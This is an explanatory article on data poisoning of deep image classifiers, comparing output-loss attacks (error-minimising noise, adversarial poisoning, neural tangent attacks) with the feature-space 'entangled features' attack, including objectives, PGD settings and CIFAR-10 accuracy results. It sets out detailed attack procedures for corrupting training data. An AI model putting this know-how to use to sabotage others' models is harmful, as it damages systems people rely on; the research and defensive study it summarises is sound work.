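# Feature-space and output-loss objectives in data poisoning attacks on deep networks

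## Poisoned training data and the parts of a network it acts on

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters the examples a machine-learning model learns from so that the model makes errors it would not otherwise make. The threat matters for deep neural networks because developers scrape much of the training data from the web, where an attacker can post an image and wait for a crawler to collect it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list, and much of it studies alterations too faint for a person to notice.

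To choose such an alteration well, an attacker needs a quantity to increase or decrease. One option is the network's output loss, which measures how wrong its final prediction is. Another is the altered image's position in the network's internal feature space, for instance its distance from the other images of its class. The two objectives are related because the network computes its prediction from the features, but optimising them can lead to different pixel changes. Comparing them requires defining some terms and explaining why attackers use either one instead of directly optimising for the damage they want.

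### The classifier and its two parts

The usual test case is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, such as frog and airplane, and a separate set of test images. Each image $x$ is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, and has a label $y$.

One can cut a deep classifier $f$ just before its last layer and write it as $f(x) = h(g(x))$. The feature extractor $g$ is everything up to the cut. It turns an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, place the cut at this penultimate layer because its activations encode high-level properties of the image; in one network they attack, the vector has 2,048 entries. The linear head $h$ is the last layer. For each class $c$ it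 holds a row of weights $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$, and it computes a score

$$s_c = w_c \cdot g(x) + b_c .$$

Since $h$ can only draw flat boundaries, $g$ has to do the hard work of pulling frogs and airplanes apart.

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$, and the output loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the label:

$$L(f(x), y) = -\log p_y .$$

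A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. The loss is about 0.01 if the network puts 99% on the correct class and about 4.6 if it puts 1% there. Standard training adjusts the weights of $g$ and $h$ together to reduce the average loss on the training images. The user cares about clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) reports 94.56% for a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, trained on the original images.

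The class centroid is the average feature vector of one class,

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} g(x_i),$$

where $n_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$ (5,000 in CIFAR-10). An average is a poor summary of a scattered cloud, so it is fair to ask why an attacker would steer by it. A regularity that researchers call neural collapse supplies the reason. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes what happens when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly: the variation within each class becomes negligible and the feature vectors gather at their centroids. The centroids themselves, as *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) summarises the later understanding, spread out at equal angles around their common mean. The rows $w_c$ of the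 head line up with them, and the network comes to act as if it assigned each image to the nearest centroid. All this concerns training images late in training. For a network that stopped early, or for images it has not met, the centroid may be a rougher guide.

### What the attacker may do

Fowl and colleagues assume a poisoner who can change the pixels of the victim's training images but does not know the victim's architecture, initial weights or training routine. The victim trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and the network's accuracy on clean data measures how well the attack worked.

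The attack is hard to spot because the labels stay correct and the changes to the images are small. An altered frog still looks like a frog and still carries the label "frog". *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary data cleaning, which looks for wrong labels, therefore finds nothing, and that discarding suspicious images does not help if the attacker has altered all of them. The perturbation $\delta_i$ of image $i$ must satisfy $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no colour value changes by more than $\epsilon$, the poison budget. The usual budget is 8/255, or 8 levels on a colour scale of 0 to 255. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) assumes, based on earlier work, that changes this small are imperceptible. In that paper's setting, the attacker adds the noise once, when the image goes online, and cannot adjust it afterwards.

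Attacks within these limits can have quite different purposes. Indiscriminate poisoning tries to lower clean accuracy as a whole. By perturbing every CIFAR-10 training image within 8/255, Fowl and colleagues brought the ResNet-18 from 94.56% down to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. Targeted poisoning tries to cause an error on one chosen test image and to leave everything else alone. Shafahi and colleagues did this to a classifier of dogs and fish by adding a single altered image to its training set, and its overall accuracy, 99.5% to begin with, fell by 0.2% on average. (There are also backdoor attacks, which plant a response to a trigger pattern and which raise other questions.)

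The terminology is not quite settled. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reserves "availability attack" for perturbing an entire training set and treats "indiscriminate data poisoning" as a separate approach, while the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) uses the two names for one class of attack. The narrower usage reflects a real difference in power. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that many indiscriminate attacks inject a small amount of bad data, perhaps 3% of the training set, and leave the clean data in place. The attacks that matter most for comparing feature-space and output-loss objectives perturb the entire training set.

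A saboteur often can't realistically control the whole training set, and gains little from a model so plainly broken that its owner throws it away. Shafahi and colleagues count easy detection as a weakness of indiscriminate attacks. But people who never wanted a company to train on their photographs want the model to be plainly broken. Huang and colleagues introduced "unlearnable examples" for this purpose, such as a selfie that looks normal to friends but is useless to a scraper. Fowl and colleagues imagine a social media company doing the same to all its users' images before publishing them, and such a company would control the whole set. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the technique as close to availability poisoning in effect but different in intent, and so call the person who perturbs the data the defender. They also warn that the same tools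 could serve malicious or anti-competitive ends. The older terms, attacker and victim, work for both uses, although the victim may be the party who took the data without asking.

### The two-level problem and its substitute

The attacker's aim is easy to write down. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of the network and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that clean images come from. In the form that Fowl and colleagues give it, the attacker solves

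$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(f(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The lower line describes the victim's training, which finds weights with a small loss on the perturbed images. In the upper line, the attacker chooses the allowed perturbations that maximize the resulting network's loss on clean images. The attacker moves first and the victim responds, which Lu and colleagues identify as a Stackelberg game.

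The loss in the upper line is the victim's loss on clean images after training. Every indiscriminate attack aims to raise this loss, including those that work entirely in feature space. An output-loss objective in the narrower sense uses the loss on the altered training images, and attacks use it only because the clean-image loss is so hard to raise directly.

The perturbations enter the upper line only through $\theta(\delta)$. Lu and colleagues note that with the weights held fixed, the gradient with respect to the poison is zero. To learn which way to change a pixel, the attacker has to know how the final weights would change in response, which means differentiating through all of training. If the victim goes through the 50,000 images 200 times in batches of 128, training takes about 78,000 weight updates. The attacker would have to trace back through all of them to take one step on some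 154 million colour values, then train again before taking the next. Fowl and colleagues call this intractable for neural networks. Early poisoning research solved the lower problem exactly, which is possible for simple models. An attempt to approximate full training with a few descent steps did not work against deep networks, as the researchers who tried it acknowledged.

So attackers solve an easier problem instead. They take a network of their own, the reference model, choose an objective $J$ that they can compute on it, and optimise the perturbations against $J$. In the simplest version, which Fowl and colleagues use, the reference model has already been trained on clean data and its weights stay fixed. Huang and colleagues instead alternate between a few updates to the reference model and a few to the perturbations, until the model's error rate is low enough. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples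 Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also alternates, but it trains the reference model on cross-entropy and defines $J$ on the model's features, which shows that the attacker's objective can differ from the network's training loss.

The tool for the optimisation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method for finding small perturbations that mislead a network. To raise $J$, each step computes

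$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change would raise $J$. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, moves every value by the same small step $\alpha$, and then applies the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$, which clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of its original. To lower $J$, PGD subtracts the step. Fowl and colleagues take 250 such steps per image. Zhu and colleagues take ten steps of 0.2/255 in each of 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, so one round can use at most a quarter of the 8/255 budget. Their whole computation takes about 3.6 hours.

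There is decent evidence that PGD comes close to maximizing the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They do not rule out isolated maxima that gradient methods miss. It seems plausible that PGD would give equally consistent results when optimizing distances in feature space, but their tests used cross-entropy and do not establish this.

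The reference model is the weaker point, because the substitute problem does not guarantee that perturbations which move $J$ on one network will spoil the training of another. They often do. The images that Fowl and colleagues perturbed with a ResNet-18 also reduced the accuracy of four other convolutional architectures to between 6% and 11%. But when Zhu and colleagues tried the same kind of poison on a plain three-layer network, its clean accuracy was 61.03%, compared with 62.12% without poison. Few victims would choose that network, since it is a weak classifier even without poison, but the result shows that the damage depends on some similarity between the reference model and the victim's model.

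### Adversarial training and its budget

The victim can also change the way it trains. Adversarial training, which researchers developed against perturbed test images, replaces each training image by the worst version of it within a set budget. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}} L(f(x+\eta;\theta),y)\Big].$$

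At each step of adversarial training, the trainer runs PGD to find a perturbation $\eta$ that raises the loss for the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Poisoning also trains the network on perturbed images, but Fowl and colleagues stress that a poison is one fixed perturbation, which the network only has to fit. Adversarial training keeps renewing its perturbations as the network changes, which teaches the network to classify correctly throughout a small region around each image.

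The victim sets the adversarial-training budget $\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$, and the attacker sets the poison budget $\epsilon_{\mathrm{poi}}$. Tao and colleagues show that when $\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}} \ge \epsilon_{\mathrm{poi}}$, the average loss on clean images is at most the average adversarial loss on the poisoned ones. The attacker moves each image by at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{poi}}$, so the original lies within $\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ of the poisoned copy. It is therefore one of the versions over which the inner maximum is taken, and its loss cannot exceed that maximum. When $\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is smaller than $\epsilon_{\mathrm{poi}}$, the original may lie more than $\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ from the poisoned copy, and the argument fails.

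This is an upper bound, so it is useful only to the extent that the adversarial loss is small. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe a consensus that poison can hardly harm a network whose adversarial-training budget is at least as large as the poison budget. They dispute it with a feature-space attack called entangled features. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy when no data is poisoned. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Zhu and colleagues measured 94.45% accuracy after standard training and 85.10% after adversarial training at 8/255.

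### One formula each

Once the attacker has given up on the two-level problem, the choice of $J$ is open. An output-loss objective applies the whole reference model, head included, and compares the result with a label:

$$J_{\mathrm{out}}(\delta_i) = L\big(h(g(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

Error-maximising poisons raise the training loss and error-minimising poisons lower it. Attackers have succeeded with both, which suggests that training loss is only a loose substitute for their goal of raising the model's test error.

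A feature-space objective stops at $g$ and measures a distance $d$ (or a similarity) to some reference point $v_i$ in feature space:

$$J_{\mathrm{feat}}(\delta_i) = d\big(g(x_i+\delta_i),\,v_i\big).$$

For entangled features, $v_i$ is a class centroid, and the attacker moves the image's feature vector away from the centroid of its own class or towards that of another. For feature collision, the targeted attack of Shafahi and colleagues, $v_i$ is the feature vector of the test image under attack. The formula includes neither the head nor the label, though the choice of $v_i$ usually depends on the label. On CIFAR-10, $J_{\mathrm{out}}$ depends on the feature vector only through ten scores, whereas $J_{\mathrm{feat}}$ can depend on every entry of the vector.

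## Attacks that optimise the output loss

An attacker who holds a reference model can alter a training image to lower or raise the model's output loss on it. In 2021, Huang and colleagues lowered the loss, reasoning that a network has little to learn from an image it already gets right. The same year, Fowl and colleagues raised it by turning every training image into an adversarial example, an input altered so that a trained network misclassifies it, while keeping the original label. Surprisingly, both methods ruined the networks trained on the altered images. The explanation lies in the details of the algorithms, mainly in which network the attacker uses to measure the loss.

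### Error-minimising noise

When a network trains, each image changes the weights through the derivative of its loss. For cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the score of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a derivative of −0.9 at the correct score. Once it puts 99% on the correct class the derivative is −0.01, so the image pulls on that score ninety times less. An image whose loss is already near zero contributes almost nothing to training. Huang and colleagues set out to put every image in that state by adding noise, so that there would seem to be nothing left to learn from it.

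Their error-minimising noise (EM) solves

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the weights of the reference model. This is the formula for adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. Both minimisations lower the same loss, which makes the problem much easier than the original two-level one. Simple alternation works. On CIFAR-10, with separate noise for each image, the procedure runs as follows.

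1. The attacker makes 10 weight updates to the reference model, training it on the images with their current noise. The noise does not change during these updates.
2. The attacker freezes the weights and goes through the whole training set. For each image, 20 steps of PGD lower the loss on the correct label.
3. The attacker measures the reference model's error rate on the perturbed training images. If it is above 1%, the procedure returns to step 1. Otherwise the attacker publishes the images.

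The attack spends far more computation on the noise than on training the reference model. With batches of 128, ten weight updates use 1,280 images, while one pass over the noise takes 20 gradients for each of 50,000 images, or a million in all. The reference model therefore has little chance to learn what a frog looks like before the noise makes that unnecessary. The stopping rule also considers only the perturbed images, and the attacker never checks how the reference model performs on clean ones.

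The noise was still effective, and a ResNet-18 that Fowl and colleagues trained on images with this noise reached a clean accuracy of only 19.85%. With random noise within the same budget, accuracy was 90.52%, so the damage comes from the direction of the changes, not their size.

A victim network does learn something from images with error-minimising noise, so the idea that nothing is left to learn explains the attack's success less well than it first appears to. The loss is near zero for the reference model, which has adapted to the noise throughout the procedure, but the victim starts from fresh weights. It gives every class roughly equal probability at first, so it gets large derivatives from the perturbed images, like any other untrained network. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, fitted a logistic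 regression (a linear head applied directly to the pixels) to CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise. It classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, compared with 48.04% for clean images. The noise evidently contains a pattern that reveals the label and that even a linear classifier can find. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut.

The method is also limited against adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) shows that adversarial perturbations can still greatly raise the loss on these images, so it proposes noise that minimises the adversarial-training loss instead.

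### Error-maximising poisons

Fowl and colleagues dropped the alternation. Their attack, adversarial poisoning (AP), uses a reference model with fixed weights $\theta^*$ and solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_i L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

This attack perturbs training images in the same way that a standard attack on a trained network perturbs test images. For CIFAR-10, the attacker trains a ResNet-18 on clean data for 40 epochs and then freezes its weights. The attacker perturbs each image with 250 PGD steps that raise the network's loss on the correct label, computing the gradients through random augmentations so that the perturbation is more likely to still work after the victim augments the images. The attacker then publishes the perturbed images with their original labels, and the victim trains a new network on them for 100 epochs.

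Since the reference model never changes, each image's perturbation is independent of the others. A social media company could therefore perturb photographs one at a time as users upload them, whereas error-minimising noise in its original form needs the whole training set at once. But the attacker needs a network already trained on clean data. Fowl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though they note that adversarial examples often transfer between networks and even between datasets.

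The reference model's architecture matters much less than how the attacker trains it. Poisons made with a ResNet-50, a VGG19, a MobileNetV2 or a plain convolutional network all reduced a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy to below 19%. But when Fowl and colleagues made the poisons with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the victim kept 81.79% accuracy.

### Any wrong class, or a chosen one

The formula above is untargeted. It lowers the probability of the correct class without specifying which wrong class should gain. The derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong class's score is that class's probability, $p_c$, so gradient ascent pushes hardest towards whichever wrong class is already the most probable. Suppose the reference model gives a frog 90% for "frog", 8% for "cat" and 0.25% for each of the other eight classes. The push on the score for "cat" is then 32 times as strong as the push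 on any other wrong class, and it grows as the attack proceeds, so a small initial difference between the wrong classes can decide which one the image ends up in.

Fowl and colleagues also tried a class-targeted version, which picks the wrong class in advance:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_i L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,\pi(y_i)), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Here $\pi$ is a permutation that maps each class to a different one. On CIFAR-10 it shifts every class three places along the list, so cat images are perturbed towards "frog" and frog images towards "truck". Their published labels remain "cat" and "frog". Both versions were tested on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

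| Clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted, budget 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Class-targeted, budget 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Untargeted, budget 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted, budget 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

On CIFAR-10 at the full budget, neither the untargeted nor the class-targeted attack has a meaningful advantage, because both leave the victim less accurate than random guessing. At half the budget the class-targeted attack is clearly more damaging, and on ImageNet the gap is very large. If anything, the comparison favours the untargeted attack, because Fowl and colleagues say that its results vary with the starting point of the perturbation and that they quote one of their better-performing sets.

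One suggested reason is that untargeted attacks on ImageNet tend to push images from many classes into a small number of wrong ones. If hens, teapots and lorries all receive a faint ostrich pattern, the pattern does not help the victim tell them apart, so the victim has to rely on the real contents of the images. If only the hens receive it, the pattern identifies the label "hen" perfectly. A permutation guarantees this for every class, since no two classes share a target, and it also guarantees that the pattern never agrees with the true class. An untargeted attack has many more chances to break this one-to-one match with 1,000 classes than with ten.

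Fowl and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they did not run the experiment that would isolate it, namely a targeted attack that deliberately sends several classes to one target. But the victims' errors fit it well. Networks that train on class-targeted poisons confuse the same pairs of classes as the attack did. If the attacker pushed dogs towards "cat", the victim calls clean cats dogs. (In a related experiment, giving the poisons the label of their target class made them useful for training again.)

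### Twenty steps or two hundred and fifty

Huang and colleagues had tried error-maximising noise before Fowl and colleagues published, and had reported that it fails as a poison when each image gets its own perturbation. They used 20 PGD steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and got the strongest result in the literature at that time. The number of steps is the obvious explanation, and tests by Fowl and colleagues partly support it. With a single large step (FGSM), a ResNet-18 victim still reached 76.35% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 16.53% with 50 PGD steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250.

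A plausible explanation is that a poison has a harder task than a test-time attack. A test-time attack only has to make a finished network misclassify an image, and twenty steps are normally enough if the network is undefended. For a poison to work, a different network, starting from other weights, must learn the added pattern during training and come to rely on it more than on the real contents of the image. Steps taken after the reference model's prediction has changed add nothing to the test-time attack, but they can keep strengthening the pattern. The Carlini–Wagner loss left the same victim at 48.40%, which fits this explanation. In its usual form, that loss stops improving once the wrong class leads by a set margin, whereas cross-entropy can always be improved by pushing further.

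Still, the evidence does not settle the matter. Fowl and colleagues did not run their attack with 20 steps. The results for fewer and more steps suggest that it would have done partial damage, leaving clean accuracy somewhere between 76% and 17%, rather than failing outright. The two groups' set-ups may also have differed in other ways that matter. For example, an unlucky starting point could have concentrated an untargeted attack on a few wrong classes. Augmentation is a less likely explanation, because with a different optimiser Fowl and colleagues got 6.17% when they included it in the attack and 6.96% when they left it out.

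### Neural tangent generalisation attacks

Neither of these attacks computes the attacker's real target, the victim's loss on clean images. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, tried to optimise a version of it directly. Their attack (NTGA) replaces the unknown victim with an infinitely wide network, for which theory gives the result of training in closed form. A fixed function called the neural tangent kernel measures how similar two images are for the purposes of training, in that an update on one image changes the prediction on the other. If such a network trains on images $X_D$ with labels $Y_D$ by gradient descent on the squared error, its average prediction for held-out images $X_V$ at time $t$ is

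$$\bar f_t(X_V) = K_{VD}\,K_{DD}^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta K_{DD} t}\big)\,Y_D .$$

The matrix $K_{DD}$ holds the kernel values between pairs of perturbed training images, $K_{VD}$ holds those between held-out images and perturbed training images, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Because the formula no longer contains the weights, the attacker can differentiate the held-out loss with respect to every pixel without backpropagating through a training run. Yuan and Wu set aside 15% of the training images as the held-out set and raised the loss on it in 10 projected gradient steps.

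The inverse of $K_{DD}$ ties all the training images together, so the attack chooses their perturbations jointly. That is expensive for a large training set, and Yuan and Wu split CIFAR-10 into blocks of 4,000 images and solved each block separately, which took about five hours. The joint choice turned out to matter a great deal. With blocks of a single image, a ResNet-18 victim kept 89.78% accuracy; with blocks of 4,000 it fell to 39.68%. (Both figures come from a fully connected stand-in for the victim.)

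The choice of $t$, the training time the attack targets, also matters. With a convolutional stand-in and a small $t$, NTGA reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy from 91.92% to 33.29%, but perturbations computed for infinitely long training only reduced it to 81.45%. Real victims stop training much earlier. NTGA therefore optimises the test loss of an idealised network at a training time the attacker has to guess.

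### The figures of 2021

At the time, then, the attack that came closest to the attacker's real objective was not the most damaging. Fowl and colleagues compared attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and adversarial poisoning did the most damage, followed by error-minimising noise. Accuracy was 31.10% under DeepConfuse, which trains a second network to generate the noise, and 53.67% under an attack based on aligning gradients. The 33.29% for NTGA is only roughly comparable, because it comes from Yuan and Wu's own experiments, which used a different training recipe. Fowl and colleagues also tested face recognition by perturbing the photographs of 50 people in a training set of more than 10,000. The network's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 16% with error-minimising noise and to 8% with class-targeted poisons.

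These numbers established that poisoning through the output loss works on deep networks, but they do not reliably show which attack is best. When Hapuarachchi and Xiong compared eight attacks on a pre-trained ResNet-50 in 2026, adversarial poisoning was the weakest, at 76.56% clean accuracy, and error-minimising noise was the strongest, at 30.76%.

### Why both directions do harm

It helps to keep three losses apart. Each uses the original labels.

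| Loss | Error-minimising noise | Error-maximising poison |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model on poisoned images | near zero | high |
| Victim on poisoned images, after training | near zero | near zero |
| Victim on clean images, after training | high | high |

The opposite signs apply only to the reference model's loss. Training lowers the victim's loss on both kinds of poison. In the experiments of Fowl and colleagues, the ResNet-18 victim correctly classified 99.99% of the error-maximising poisons, which the attacker had chosen for their high loss on the reference model, but only 6.16% of the clean originals of those images. Fowl and colleagues observe that, for a network trained on the poisons, the clean images are the adversarial examples.

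The two attacks also use different reference models. Error-maximising poisons are optimised against a model trained on clean images, which stands in for a normal network. Error-minimising noise is optimised together with a model trained on the perturbed images, which stands in for the victim. A poison can have a high loss on a normal network and a low loss on a poisoned one, and successful error-maximising poisons have both.

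Whether an attack minimises or maximises the output loss depends partly on how the objective is written. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes the class-targeted attack of Fowl and colleagues as minimising the classification loss with target labels on a fixed, pre-trained model. Error-minimising noise also minimises a classification loss, but it uses the true labels and a model that is trained along with the noise.

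A toy example shows why this pairing of label and reference model makes sense. Suppose the two classes are $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a classifier can use only one number $z$, the strength of some faint pattern in the image. In clean images, $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1. A classifier trained on clean images answers $+1$ when $z$ is positive and is right 84% of the time. Suppose also that the poison budget lets the attacker shift $z$ by 3.

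The attacker raises the loss of this clean-trained classifier by shifting $z$ against the label, so that the mean of $z$ becomes −2 for class $+1$ and +2 for class $-1$. A victim model trained on these images learns the reversed rule. It classifies 98% of the poisoned images correctly, but 16% of clean ones.

To lower the loss of the same classifier, the attacker shifts $z$ towards the label, which moves the means to +4 and −4. The victim still learns the correct rule and gets 84% of clean images right, so lowering the loss does no harm in this example. Lowering the loss does do harm if the pattern carries no information in clean images, so that $z$ has mean 0 for both classes. The same shift then produces means of +3 and −3, and the victim fits 99.9% of the poisoned images but classifies clean images no better than chance.

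This suggests why error-minimising noise relies on a reference model that trains along with it. A network trained on clean images would steer the noise towards patterns that are also useful in clean images, whereas a network trained only on noisy images may not have learned those patterns. The example also fits the early CIFAR-10 results, in which error-maximising poisons reduced accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing and error-minimising noise did not. However, the example is simplified, because it gives the victim only one pattern to use. A real network could also use the rest of the image, and both attacks depend on it mostly failing to do so.

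Zhu and colleagues propose mutual information as a common measure for attacks that raise the reference model's loss and attacks that lower it. They measure how much can be learned about a network's features for clean images from its features for poisoned ones. They report that effective poisons reduce this mutual information and that accuracy falls along with it. On this account, whether an attacker raises or lowers the loss matters only through the effect on the victim's features.

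## Attacks that mix classes in feature space

Networks fit error-minimising and error-maximising poisons almost perfectly, because the label can be predicted from the noise. In 2023 Wen and colleagues introduced entangled features (EntF), an attack that instead makes images of different classes share features. This makes the label harder to predict from the features, so the images are less useful for training. They designed the attack for victims who use adversarial training, which earlier poisons had hardly harmed.

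### Push and pull

The code that Wen and colleagues published has three stages.

1. The attacker trains a reference model on the clean images. This is itself adversarial training, with a budget of 4/255 in the code's example, because the attacker wants a feature space similar to the one an adversarially trained victim will develop.
2. The attacker runs the clean images through the finished reference model and computes the centroid of each class.
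3. The attacker perturbs each image within the poison budget, 8/255 in the example, while the model and the centroids stay fixed.

Let $g^*$ be the reference model's feature extractor and $\mu_c$ the centroid of its features for only the clean training images of class $c$.

Wen (2024), in *(Un)Trustworthy Data in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a dissertation that restates the attack, gives two versions of the last stage. EntF-push moves each image as far as possible from the centroid of its own class:

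$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \big\|g^*(x_i+\delta_i) - \mu_{y_i}\big\|_2 .$$

EntF-pull moves each image as close as possible to the centroid of the nearest other class:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \big\|g^*(x_i+\delta_i) - \mu_{y'_i}\big\|_2, \qquad y'_i = \arg\min_{c \neq y_i} \big\|g^*(x_i) - \mu_c\big\|_2 .$$

In both versions, Wen measures distance at the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 and takes 300 PGD steps of 0.4/255, computing the gradients through data augmentation. Twenty steps in one direction would reach the perturbation limit of 8/255, so most of the steps adjust the perturbation within that limit.

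EntF-pull always moves an image's features toward another class, whereas EntF-push moves them further in the direction in which they already deviate from their class average. This is because the gradient of the squared distance in EntF-push with respect to the feature vector is $2(g^*(x) - \mu_y)$. A frog image whose features in the reference model are slightly cat-like therefore becomes more cat-like. If no other class lies in the direction of the deviation, the features move into an empty region, at least at first, and whether the model then misclassifies the image depends on the geometry of the feature space.

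Because the centroids are fixed, the attacker can perturb the images one at a time, and a rough estimate of the centroids is enough. In one experiment, Wen poisoned a fifth of CIFAR-10. The victim's accuracy was 81.41% when the centroids were computed from the whole clean dataset and 81.84% when they were computed only from the images to be poisoned.

### Why shared features should do harm

Suppose that equal numbers of cat and frog images have the same feature vector. A linear head computes the same scores for all of them, so its average loss on them is lowest when it gives each class a probability of 50%. The loss on each image is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With a shortcut, by contrast, the head can drive the loss close to zero.

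This argument holds for the reference model's features, but the victim trains its own feature extractor, which might learn features that still separate the cats from the frogs. The attack therefore relies on the victim learning features similar to the reference model's. There is some evidence that this happens. Wen made poisons with a ResNet-18 and tested them on four other architectures. Under adversarial training, all four lost between 11 and 14 points of clean accuracy, about as much as a ResNet-18 did.

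The choice of the penultimate layer also makes sense on this account. Only the linear head comes after it, and a linear head cannot separate classes that thoroughly overlap. If the attacker made the classes overlap only roughly at an earlier layer, later nonlinear layers might separate them again.

Mixed features would also explain why the attack works despite Tao and colleagues' upper bound on the clean loss. The bound still holds, but Wen argues that adversarial training cannot make the adversarial loss small on entangled images, so the bound is too high to protect the victim. Curves of the adversarial loss during training on clean and poisoned data support this argument.

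EntF-pull could, however, swap classes instead of mixing them. If every cat moved all the way to the dog centroid and every dog to the cat centroid, the two classes would be as easy to separate as before, and a new network could learn the exchanged features as a shortcut, much as it does with class-targeted error-maximising poisons. A full swap is less likely because the nearest other class can differ between images of one class, so a centroid attracts images with several labels. The perturbation budget also probably stops many images before they reach it.

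Experiments with cross-entropy suggest that it matters whether a poison mixes classes or exchanges them. ADVIN, a class-targeted poison that also uses an adversarially trained reference model, left an adversarially trained victim with 86.76% accuracy, slightly above the 84.88% it reached without poison. When Wen raised the cross-entropy on the correct label without choosing a target class, the features became somewhat entangled and accuracy fell to 72.86%. EntF-push, with the same reference model, lowered it to 71.57%. An output-loss objective can therefore mix classes too, and on CIFAR-10 it did nearly as much damage as EntF-push. The gap was wider on two harder datasets.

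EntF deliberately sends many classes to the same place in feature space, which Fowl and colleagues suspected weakens a poison under standard training. EntF can still work, probably because a robust reference model makes the attacker change some of the images' real content, leaving the victim model less of it to learn from.

### Choosing between them

EntF-pull left the victim with 72.99% accuracy, so the two versions differ by only 1.4 points. Wen prefers EntF-push because EntF-pull requires the attacker to rank the distances from each image to the class centroids, and its results may depend on how the attacker picks the destination class.

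The added computation seems a weak reason on CIFAR-10, because finding the nearest centroid takes one pass through the network and a comparison of ten distances per image, far less computation than 300 gradient steps. The dependence on the destination is a better reason, because the class-targeted cross-entropy attack did so badly.

The reference model matters more than the choice between push and pull, though Wen found that the attack works against adversarial training for any reference budget between 2/255 and 8/255. An attacker who does not know how the victim will train can use several reference models at once. The objective in this hybrid version is a weighted sum of each model's distance between the image and the class centroid. Every model needs its own centroids because different networks do not share feature-space coordinates.

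### Evidence of overlap

The direct evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which arrange high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. In Wen's plots, the features of clean CIFAR-10 images form separate clusters by class, while those of the EntF images overlap across classes. Plots of the earlier attacks show well-separated classes. When only part of the dataset is poisoned, the mixed region grows as the poisoned share increases.

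All these plots use features from the reference model, the network the attacker optimised against. They confirm that PGD achieved its objective but do not show that the victim's features overlap. The plots of earlier attacks have the same limitation. A poison may look harmless in the reference model's feature space and still change what a victim learns.

In a control experiment, Wen reversed the sign of EntF-push, so that each image moved towards its own centroid, and the victim's accuracy rose to 88.72%. The amount of noise and the use of a robust reference model did not change, which shows that the damage depends on the direction in which the features move.

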